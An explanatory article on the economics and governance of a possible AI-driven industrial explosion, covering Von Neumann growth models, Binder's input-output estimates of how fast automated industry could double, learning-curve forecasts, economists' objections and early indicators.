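# Governing an AI-driven industrial explosion in robotics and manufacturing

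## What an industrial explosion is and what governing it involves

An industrial explosion is rapid, compounding growth in physical production that could begin once machines directed by artificial intelligence (AI) can build more of themselves without human labour. Until now every factory has needed workers, so the supply of workers has limited growth. If AI and robots took over the mental and physical work, an economy could turn most of its output into more factories and robots. Some researchers calculate that production would then double about once a year instead of over decades. No economy has yet grown this way, and economists disagree about whether one will. Such growth would matter to governments because they designed their permits, statistics, property law and arms treaties for industry that changes slowly.

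### A network that builds a second network

A hypothetical industrial district has an iron mine, a steel mill, a machine-tool works, a chip plant, a robot assembly plant and a power station. Robots dig the ore, tend the furnaces, drive the trucks and repair one another, while AI systems in a data centre plan the work. The district sends most of its output to an empty site nearby: beams, motors, lathes, controllers, generating equipment, and the robots that will assemble them. After a year, the site holds a second district that is as large as the first and can also build a copy of itself. The two districts then build two more, and after ten such doublings there are 1,024.

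In an industrial explosion, many machines across many factories would together do the copying, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. No single robot would copy itself, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar stress in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Such a network is called a self-replicating industry. It includes the machines that make assembly lines, which answers the old objection that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. A country's automated capacity is the robots, factories, power plants, mines and data centres that can run without human workers, and the doubling time is how long that capacity takes to double.

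Ordinary automation has gone on for two centuries without causing an industrial explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain that machines have always complemented human labour, so a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work alongside them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applies the same reasoning to investment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would stand idle without enough workers to run them. If factories didn't need workers, this reason for limiting investment would disappear. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a forecast of humanoid robot numbers, uses one term for robots that human-run industry makes and sells, and a separate, hypothetical term for robots that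 help make robots. Only the second process could drive an industrial explosion.

### Why it would probably follow an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide this process into three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. In the second, AI designs better chips, and manufacturers need many months to print enough of them. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the third loop to start last. It includes mining, transport and construction, so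 it overlaps heavily with an industrial explosion.

Davidson and Hadshar have several reasons to expect AI to automate software research before physical work. Software research is narrower and happens entirely on computers, where AI companies can record every step as training data, while data on how a pipefitter works is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of an AI model soon after training it, whereas someone who perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow would still need years to produce millions. The technologies also improve at different speeds. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, compared with perhaps one to four years for robots.

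A feedback loop that starts later and runs more slowly is not necessarily weaker. The three researchers give the software loop alone about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress, and the chip-production loop about 80 per cent. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, but twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, so long as materials hold out. Both figures are judgements, and both leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict, which matter most for governing the process.

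It is less clear how long the gap between the two explosions would last. Binder expects physical automation to come soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that a system able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Even so, he thinks total production would take several years to double the first time, because the first automated factories would have to be built by an economy that makes few robots and machine tools.

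### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. They call their work a rough research note, which they published for feedback and are less confident in than usual, so the numbers below are tentative.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could watch them, advise each one in real time, redesign the production process and coordinate large projects. One estimate of the gain multiplies three factors. Bringing average workers close to the best ones might double output, since studies within firms find the very best workers 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the mean. Running every firm as well as the top firms might triple it. Moving office workers into manual jobs, once AI has taken over their old ones, might double it again. Together these give a twelvefold increase,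 rounded to about tenfold. Top firms probably owe some of their lead to better workers and equipment, so the multiplication may count part of the gain twice, and former office workers would add little to manual work without tools. The tenfold rise would also happen only once, because people can only work so efficiently.

Robots take over in the second stage, first alongside people and eventually in every task, until autonomous factories can do all the work of making more factories. Growth begins to compound at this stage. Many of the early machines might be humanoid, since engineers designed today's equipment for human bodies, and later ones would take whatever shape suited the job. The source's tentative estimate for the first doubling is about a year, although one passage gives "a few years" instead.

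The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things, such as bacteria, reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface per unit of mass through which to absorb material. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which is the basis for the estimate that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. This is by far the most speculative part of the scheme. Fruit flies are evidence that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but it is unclear whether anything that fast could also rebuild a steel industry. The governance problem does not depend on this stage, because the second alone would be enough to overwhelm present institutions.

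### Where the idea comes from

The economics is older than the robots. The mathematician John von Neumann presented a model of a self-expanding economy at Princeton in 1932, which reached English readers as von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. In it, people make goods chiefly out of other goods, by processes that may run in a circle. Process $i$ uses up an amount $a_{ij}$ of good $j$ and yields an amount $b_{ij}$, and the economy runs each process at some intensity $x_i$. The economy can grow by a factor $\alpha$ each period, without changing its proportions, if for every good $j$

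$$\alpha \sum_i a_{ij}x_i \le \sum_i b_{ij}x_i .$$

This period's output of each good must cover what next period's larger economy will need. Suppose a network uses up 100 tonnes of steel and 10 robots and ends the period with 200 tonnes and 15 robots. Steel has doubled but robots have grown by only 50%, so the whole network can grow by only 50%. Moving effort from steel to robots would raise that rate. The Von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate that any mix of processes can reach.

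Von Neumann got this result by assuming that labour could expand without limit and that everyone reinvested all income beyond the necessities of life. Neither assumption was true of any economy he knew. His 1932 model has come back into use because full automation would make the first assumption nearly true.

Von Neumann also started the engineering side of the subject, with a theory of machines that reproduce. In one version, a machine floating in a sea of spare parts picks out the ones on its instruction tape, assembles a duplicate of itself and copies the tape. But somebody has to supply the parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, addresses this problem of closure, which is whether a system can provide every material, part and assembly technique it needs. The team sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, use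 local resources and build copies of itself, but NASA never built it. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the idea of self-replicating robots already had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

As a by-product of the study, the NASA engineer Georg von Tiesenhausen worked out how an operator might manage a field of self-replicating factories. In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen 1982), the operator's tasks include controlling the field's rate of growth and stopping that growth once it reaches the planned capacity. He could treat a growth limit as ordinary good design because his factories had a single operator, whereas factories on Earth would belong to competing firms and rival states.

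In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each change of era multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. He writes that another such jump would bring a doubling time of a week to a month, though his own multipliers give three weeks to three months. Two past transitions are a thin basis for predicting another. His explanation of the cause has held up better. He argues that human time and attention are the only things permanently in short supply, so only something that replaced them could change the growth rate of the whole economy.

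Most work that uses the term "industrial explosion" dates from 2025 and 2026. Binder applied von Neumann's method to official input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and estimated that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods would double in size in roughly a year. The field is still small. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill estimated that it gets around 1 per cent of the attention that the intelligence explosion does.

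### Why it is a governance problem

If capacity doubles every year, at least half of it is always less than a year old. Regulators who inspected, taxed and mapped the industrial base more than a year ago would have covered less than half of what now exists. The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates, assuming steady growth and no scrapping of old plant.

| Doubling time | Share of capacity less than a year old | Growth over five years |
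|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3% | 1.2 times |
| 4 years | 16% | 2.4 times |
| 2 years | 29% | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | 50% | 32 times |

The US Census Bureau surveys what industries buy from each other every five years, and statisticians then need years more to assemble the tables. In August 2026, the latest detailed set covered 2017. If the economy had doubled every year since then, it would be 512 times the size of the one in the tables.

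In an industrial explosion, regulatory procedures that take years would be dangerous, but short delays would matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice. If industrial capacity doubled every year, it would grow about 6 per cent in a month, which a regulator could manage. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so that people have a tenth of the time to respond to events.

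There is a cost on the other side as well. Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so a government that simply blocked automated industry would be withholding houses and hospitals along with the hazards. Governing an industrial explosion, in practice, comes down to seven tasks:

1. Governments have to estimate how fast automated capacity could double, and which shortages would slow it.
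2. They need measurements that can tell the start of self-sustaining growth from an ordinary boom in robot sales.
3. Lawmakers must decide who owns the automated factories and robots, and what income reaches people whose labour nobody needs to buy.
4. Permitting agencies have to judge new plants quickly enough to keep up with construction, without waving them through.
5. Somebody must limit the total load on land, water and climate, which can become dangerous even when every single plant meets its own standard.
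6. Security officials have to deal with civilian factories that their owners, or a government, could switch to making weapons.
7. Rival states need to agree on growth limits that each can check, because a country that holds back alone may fall behind one that does not.

Some people doubt the premise behind all seven. The most common objection, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* traces to work by economists in 2019, is that rapid progress on some tasks cannot sustain growth while other essential tasks still need people. One Nobel laureate estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade, but Binder rejects this figure because it in effect assumes that AI will not improve on its 2023 abilities. After reviewing the growth literature, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* describes forecasts of output after AGI as "radically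 assumption-sensitive". A sympathetic reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Most of these doubts concern particular assumptions in the growth models, such as how many tasks machines can do and how much output owners reinvest, so testing them means working through the growth estimates.

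## Estimating how fast automated industry could grow

Even an economy that reinvested everything it produced would take time to double, because new factories need steel, machine tools and power from existing ones. The doubling time depends mostly on how much equipment each industry needs to produce a dollar of goods per year. The Von Neumann growth rate measures how fast such an economy could grow, and an example with two industries shows how to calculate it.

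### An economy with two industries

Suppose one industry makes machines, the other makes materials, and labour costs nothing for the moment. Their recipes are as follows.

| To produce $1 a year of | Materials used up | Machines that must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.30 | $1 |
| Materials | $0.20 | $2 |

Materials are a flow because production uses them up, as when a worker makes steel into a lathe. Machines are a stock because they remain in use from year to year. Doubling output requires doubling the stock, so output can grow only as fast as the stock does. In this economy, 7 per cent of the stock wears out every year.

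1. Let the machine industry turn out $100 of machines a year. It uses up $30 of materials, and the materials industry has to make that $30 plus whatever it uses itself. Its output $R$ satisfies $R = 30 + 0.2R$, so $R$ is $37.50.
2. The machine industry needs $100 of machines in place and the materials industry needs $75, which makes $175 in all.
3. Wear destroys 7 per cent of that stock over the year, or $12.25. Replacing it takes $12.25 of the new machines, and the other $87.75 enlarge the stock.
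4. Since $87.75 is about half of $175, the economy grows at 0.50 a year.

New machines start making more machines within the year, so this growth compounds continuously. The economy is 1.65 times as large after a year and doubles in about 1.4 years (0.69 ÷ 0.50).

The rate holds only while owners keep the two industries in the right proportion. If they started with $70 of machines in the machine industry and $105 in the materials industry, half the materials plants would sit idle and the economy would grow at 0.33 a year until the mix shifted. The American economy is in roughly that position. The second part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how it would move to the fastest-growing mix.

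Replacing workers with robots slows growth a little, because the economy has to build the robots too. Suppose that producing $1 of machines a year also requires $0.25 of robots, which take the same inputs to build as other machines and wear out at the same rate. For simplicity, assume that labour in the materials industry is free. The stock needed to produce $100 of machines a year then rises from $175 to $200. Replacing worn-out machines uses $14 of that output, and the remaining $86 expands the stock at a rate of 0.43 a year, doubling it in 1.6 years.

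Some changes to the recipe slow growth much more than others. Without the robots, growth falls from 0.50 to 0.33 if each machine takes twice the materials. It falls to 0.22, a doubling time of more than three years, if both industries need twice the equipment. Estimates of this kind therefore depend mainly on how much capital production ties up.

With hundreds of industries the arithmetic has the same shape. Let $x$ be the list of every industry's yearly output, $A$ the table of materials each industry uses up, $B$ the table of equipment and buildings it must hold, and $D$ the table of replacements for what wears out. If all output goes back into production, then

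$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx .$$

Everything the economy makes goes into other products, replaces worn-out capital or adds new capital. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of non-negative numbers, shows that there is a single largest growth rate $g$ and that only one mix of industries $x$ can sustain it.

### What the American data give

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that his projection was within a couple of percentage points. This is a reason to trust fixed recipes for five years of ordinary growth, but it is weaker evidence about an economy that has grown thirtyfold.

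In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (revised May 2026), Binder fills in the three tables for 398 American industries. The recipes for materials come from the 2017 input-output tables. For capital, he uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis's records of the equipment and structures each industry owns. Privately owned capital comes to about $27 trillion, and he adds highways, water systems and public power plants to reach about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 per cent, so the 7 per cent in the example above is a reasonable average. He leaves out foreign trade and assumes no new technology beyond what replaces the workers.

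The growth rate depends on how many hours plants run, so Binder estimates it for four cases. In the first, factories operate as they did when the Census Bureau surveyed them. In "full production" they use all their machines during the shifts they already staff. In "emergency" they run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. The last case is a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the emergency case and the maximum, because robots could change tools faster than people but furnaces would still need to cool. The table gives annual growth rates, and each row adds another factor that slows growth to those in the rows above.

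| | Current hours | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers replace labour | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

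With no consumption, the economy grows at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, doubling every nine to 14 months. The last row comes from a standard model of how a patient planner would divide output between consumption now and growth later, and it would change considerably under other assumptions about saving. Binder's August 2026 article uses a simpler case, in which owners reinvest half of all output and the economy doubles every 20 months.

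Binder's model follows American statisticians in estimating depreciation by calendar time, so a machine loses the same value each year whether it runs 40 hours a week or 168. This assumption raises the growth estimates for the faster cases. If machines wore out in proportion to their use, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower in the emergency case and about 9 points lower at the maximum, though neither correction changes the overall picture much.

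In the growing economy, construction would rise from under 5 per cent of output to almost 20, and machinery from about 1 per cent to 17. Robots would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5, which explains why replacing labour costs so little in the table.

That result depends on prices that nobody has yet paid at scale. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000, about what a mass-produced car costs to build, and that works nearly every hour of the year, as many hours as about four workers. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For the computing that controls the robot, and for the AI that replaces office workers, he uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a thousand trillion calculations a second can match a human brain. By that estimate, one $425,000 server, with its share of the building, power supply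 and cooling, replaces about 130 workers.

Binder tests these guesses by making both the robots and the computing ten times as expensive. Growth in the emergency case falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. He writes in his article that a tenfold rise "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which understates a fall of about 40 per cent, but he is right that growth would stay very fast by any historical standard.

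The computing guess is the less certain of the two. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and the test covers only one. When Binder first posted the calculation, as *AI Industrial Takeoff*, even a reader who expected fast growth wanted him to look at chip factories, because many people think they will be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to matter much and that an economy can make up for slow chip plants by building more of them. He added that he had not investigated in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of the tables. He accepts that if AI labour needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, this could slow growth a lot, but he expects costs to fall quickly enough to make the slowdown temporary.

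Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. The results for sixteen of them range from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France. He sets aside Ireland, where multinational firms book profits far from their factories, and Britain, where the capital data look faulty. The United States comes out at 0.54 in this version against 0.61 in the detailed one, because averaging industries together hides the fast ones. All the countries are rich and most have similar factories, so the agreement mostly shows that Binder's answer is not an artefact of how the United States keeps its national accounts.

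### Faster recipes and the limits of physics

Binder's first figures are based on American factories in 2017, which suited human workers at human wages. He expects an economy of robots to grow faster, and has tried to estimate how much faster without assuming any new inventions. Such an economy would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll systems. Removing them, and shortening construction to the fastest times builders have already achieved, raises growth in the emergency case to 0.88 a year. He then assumes that AI managers close about a third of the gap between average and leading plants, and that owners build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Less durable equipment makes sense at this speed because an economy that doubles yearly would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all of the machine's useful work would come when it was too small a part of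 the economy to matter. Finally, he assumes that firms use more robots and less specialised machinery. Together, the changes bring growth to about 1.3 a year.

Binder also ran the calculation on older American tables and found that the free-labour rate has more than halved since 1947. Over that period, firms replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but required more capital per tonne of steel. If robots made labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment would be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and a great deal of equipment. When Binder lets his model choose the best recipe from five different years for each of the 97 industries he can compare, and adds most of the other changes, growth rises as high as 1.8 a year. He gets 1.12 when he uses only the goods he can compare in physical units and removes only the offices and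 cabs.

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The historical comparison is more convincing than the figures for cheaper equipment, because people did once run those mills. Binder took the limits on how far each kind of capital could shrink from estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says that no empirical numbers support them.

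A fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how fast physics would let industry grow with new technology. Binder uses the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy that went into making it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if every other input were free, an economy running on such panels could grow no faster than one over the payback time, or 10% a day.

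With present technology, this limit is tight. In an economy that ran entirely on today's solar farms, the electricity industry would need about 1.6 years of its own output to build its plant, and the whole economy could grow at no more than 0.48 a year. Binder then designs the lightest solar power system he can, using a plastic film more like the sheeting farmers lay over soil than a modern panel. Robots would unroll it on the ground and replace it after a year. Including iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the time needed to build them, energy supply could double in about 16 days. Across his four designs, and allowing for slow transport, the doubling time stays between ten days and a month.

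These figures are upper limits for one industry. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Even if energy were free, growth in the 2017 data would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year before machine tools and steel became the constraint. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might limit growth more than energy does, but says their long supply chains are difficult to analyse from first principles.

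### Rougher estimates, and the argument for weeks

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar starting speed a year earlier by much simpler means. One method compares the value of industrial capital with the value it adds in a year. They print the two figures as $2.6bn and $5.4bn, but these must be trillions, since American firms alone hold about $27 trillion of equipment and structures. They also print the formula for the doubling time upside down. If $5.4 trillion of capital produces $2.6 trillion a year and all of that output is reinvested, the growth rate is 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time is about 1.4 years. The close match with the two-industry example is reassuring, but it isn't independent support, because both calculations divide output by the capital behind it. A single ratio also cannot show whether one industry, such as electricity, would hold back the rest.

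The other method is robot payback, the time a robot takes to earn what it cost. Investors can use it to decide whether to buy the first robots, but alone it is a poor guide to growth. At Binder's prices, a robot pays for itself in six weeks while his economy takes about a year to double, because a robot can't make another robot without a furnace, a lathe and a building. The payback calculation also values the robot's labour at today's wage, but wages would be very different in a world with billions of robots.

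In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots became twice as easy to make, they would multiply twice as fast. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time total production doubles, a pattern economists call a learning curve. By the estimates Davidson and Hadshar collect, halving costs takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. They treat computer chips under Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in chips, as an outlier at only 0.2. For robots, they settle on 1 to 5 doublings.

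The table shows how long it takes before the number of robots doubles every week, assuming the first doubling takes a year and each later one is faster, as the learning curve predicts.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth in the number of robots | Time until robots double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 times | 2 years |
| 3 | 140,000 times | 5 years |
| 5 | 380 million times | 8 years |

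Davidson and Hadshar extend the calculation to the Earth's physical limits. They suppose that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powers robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does. That would run about 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids companies had built when they wrote, which was under 100,000. By then, the doubling time would be a few days on a cautious learning curve, a few hours on the middle curve and less than a second on the steepest.

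Machines that dig ore and cast steel can't copy themselves in under a second, so the steepest curve obviously stops being meaningful before that point, and the method doesn't show where the gentler curves stop being meaningful. Robots are also only one part of the capital. In Binder's emergency case, making labour completely free raises growth only from 0.79 to 0.85, so cheaper robots by themselves would barely speed up growth. The learning has to extend to buildings, furnaces and power lines as well. Davidson and Hadshar mention this problem as a caveat, but it deserves more weight because construction makes up a fifth of Binder's fastest-growing economy.

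The comparison with fruit flies and rats is weaker support, since those animals eat food that something else has already made. Biology does show that matter can copy itself quickly, and the fastest algae double in a couple of hours. But Binder points out that algae cannot hold a large structure steady or send electricity across a country. His solar film is better evidence for industry because he adds up the materials and energy for each component. The film also allows doubling within weeks, at least for energy. "Weeks" is therefore a reasonable guess at the limit after long technical progress. As a forecast for the first decade, it depends on learning curves holding far outside the range where anyone has measured them.

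### Objections from economists

The 1 per cent estimate by Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu is so far below Binder's figures that the two cannot be forecasting the same event. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes growth of 20 per cent a year as explosive. Binder's slowest rate, 0.23 a year after consumption, would make an economy ten times as large in a decade. Acemoglu in effect estimates the impact of the AI of 2023, which can help with some office tasks, while Binder assumes an AI that can do all the work. Binder concludes that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation will not happen, and adds that this "may be right". If he is correct, the dispute depends on what engineers will achieve, which growth economics cannot settle.

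Some tasks might resist automation for a long time, but Binder replies that output can keep growing while displaced workers move into those tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour runs short. If they must do one task in four, it can grow only fourfold, or two doublings. This argument works best when the remaining share is small and ordinary people can do the work, because displaced accountants couldn't, for example, get a new chip plant to run properly. However, only tasks in the chain from mine to machine count, so whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect how fast factories can build factories.

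Dexterity is the obstacle most people have in mind. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch, and that robot hands are already better than that. AI-controlled machines can now fold laundry and assemble boxes with simple grippers, and engineers could redesign production so that tools bolt directly to a robot's arm. The amputees show that crude hands are enough when a human brain directs them, but not whether AI can direct a machine as reliably when a furnace door jams or a pipe fitting has the wrong thread. Binder assumes it can, because he defines AGI as a system that can do such things. The growth model offers little evidence that such a system is near.

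Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the eventual growth rate, though it could delay fast growth. Factories took decades to reorganise around earlier technologies. Binder answers that AI workers would spread more like new employees than like railways, and that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. He also considers a few years of delay small, given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But his evidence is about software, which people can install in an afternoon. Robots have to be built first, and the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. The delay could matter a great deal to governments, because it would give them time to prepare.

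Economists also expect "cost disease", in which services that still need people become more expensive relative to goods that machines make. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker describes how, when automation made goods cheaper in the past, people spent the savings on services. Asked why people wouldn't buy more automated goods instead, the speaker says the example isn't a forecast and only shows how hard such predictions are. If people always spent half their income on manufactured goods and half on human services, and goods output rose 32-fold while services stayed level, living standards as economists usually measure them would rise by the square root of 32, or less than sixfold. GDP could therefore grow far more slowly than industry, and both Binder and a cautious economist could be right about the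 numbers they care about. Physical output is the better measure for concerns about weapons, land or pollution, which depend on how much gets built.

### The knife-edge objection

The most interesting criticism goes to the mathematics. Samuel Hammond makes it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, where his targets are Davidson's earlier growth forecasts and those of Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Economists often write output as

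$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha},$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $A$ stands for technology and $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to more capital. The economist Anton Korinek told the podcast Clearer Thinking that about two-thirds of output now pays for labour, which puts $\alpha$ near one-third. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine then adds less than the one before. If machines can do all the labour, $L$ drops out, $\alpha$ becomes 1, and output rises in step with capital for ever.

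Hammond objects that the explosive forecasts depend on the exponent being exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to ordinary rates, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. He calls the forecasts "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". He expects more growth from AI than most people do, but thinks the explosive forecasts are too high by orders of magnitude.

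He is right about the model over an unlimited future. But a government would care first about the next five or ten doublings, and over that span it matters much less whether $\alpha$ is exactly 1 or slightly below it. If owners reinvest a constant share of output and wear is small, the growth rate falls in proportion to $K^{\alpha-1}$. The table shows how much of the initial growth rate remains.

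| Exponent $\alpha$ | After 5 doublings (32 times the capital) | After 10 doublings (1,024 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 84% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 13% |
| 0.33 (today, with fixed labour) | 10% | 1% |

With an exponent of 0.9, an economy that began by doubling in a year would still double in about 17 months after growing 32-fold. At 0.7 it would need almost three years, and the explosion would be fading. So it matters whether the exponent is nearer 0.9 or 0.7, which depends on how much production relies on things that machines cannot copy, such as good land and rich ore. Binder's allowance for costlier mining and fuel lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70, about as much as an exponent of 0.9 would over two doublings. This is weak evidence for any particular exponent, but it suggests that diminishing returns would take many doublings to stop the explosion.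 Hammond's argument is stronger against forecasts that output will grow to infinity, and against extending a learning curve across nine orders of magnitude.

### Possible, or likely?

Vasco Grilo, the reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview, was right that Binder's work provides little evidence about likelihood, and Binder largely concedes this. He calculates a maximum growth rate for an economy that has already automated its work. To estimate the probability of such growth, one would have to multiply the chances that AI reaches that point, that it can run factories and mines as well as offices, and that governments and owners let it expand.

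In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu assessed those chances by examining nine counterarguments, among them regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth "seems currently unwarranted". They left four questions open: how strictly governments would regulate AI, whether physical bottlenecks would slow production, how much superhuman abilities are worth, and how quickly AI would automate tasks. On physical bottlenecks, Binder's tables make it harder to argue that steel, machinery or mining would hold growth to a few per cent a year once labour was free. On regulation, he argues that some country would always allow the robots because the profits would be enormous, but he offers no data for this. He assumes the pace of automation. A government using his growth rates would therefore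 have to treat them as conditional on his assumptions, and look elsewhere for signs that those assumptions were being met.

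## Telling whether it has begun

Total output would be a poor indicator that an industrial explosion had begun. Self-replicating industry would have to start with existing equipment, and today's economy makes very little of the kind it would need. As the growth estimates showed, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of American output to about 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Primary metals, such as raw steel and aluminium, would have to rise from 0.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Machine builders would have to increase their share of output about sixteenfold using the machine tools they already have.

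### The slow first doubling

Binder first works out the timing with a simple model. Investors set up a fully automated sector inside an ordinary economy and add a fraction $s$ of national output $Y$ to it every year. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital $K$ also grows by itself at a rate $g$:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + sY .$$

If producing a dollar of output a year takes $\kappa$ dollars of capital, the new sector matches the rest of the economy, and so doubles total output, after

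$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{g\kappa}{s}\right)$$

years. Americans put about 13 per cent of output into buildings and equipment, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit for $s$. With $g$ at 0.6 and $\kappa$ at 3, investing all of that in the automated sector would double output in 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1 per cent, or roughly $30 billion a year, would double it in 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five years and about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 makes the process less than three times as long, so a few large companies could start it without any national programme.

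The small version would be easy to miss. By the same formula, the automated sector would produce about 1 per cent as much as the rest of the economy after five years, about 7 per cent as much after eight, and an equal amount after twelve and a half.

Binder's full model has 71 real industries in place of the single new sector. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and new equipment has to come from the output left after industries have used up their materials, replaced worn-out machines and supplied households. Binder holds household consumption at today's level, so that nobody gets poorer, and leaves foreign trade unchanged. The planner's final goal hardly matters, because the turnpike theorem shows that over a long enough period the best plan is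 to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries first, just as a driver with far to go should head for the motorway.

In the model, machinery and metals double within months. Electricity is much slower, because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder estimates that generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling takes 2.4 years if factories run around the clock and finish new plants instantly. If construction adds a half-year lag and people consume half of all output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Robots go from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year. Scrapping offices and shops for parts would save a few months at most, even with generous assumptions about salvage, since people still use most buildings and much of the surplus is housing.

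Real investors would probably be slower than the planner, who has perfect foresight and faces no delays in getting loans or permits. The model also assumes that mature automated production methods exist from the first day. On the other hand, firms would probably have bought a lot of automation before AGI arrived, and a country could import machine tools, which Binder rules out by holding trade fixed.

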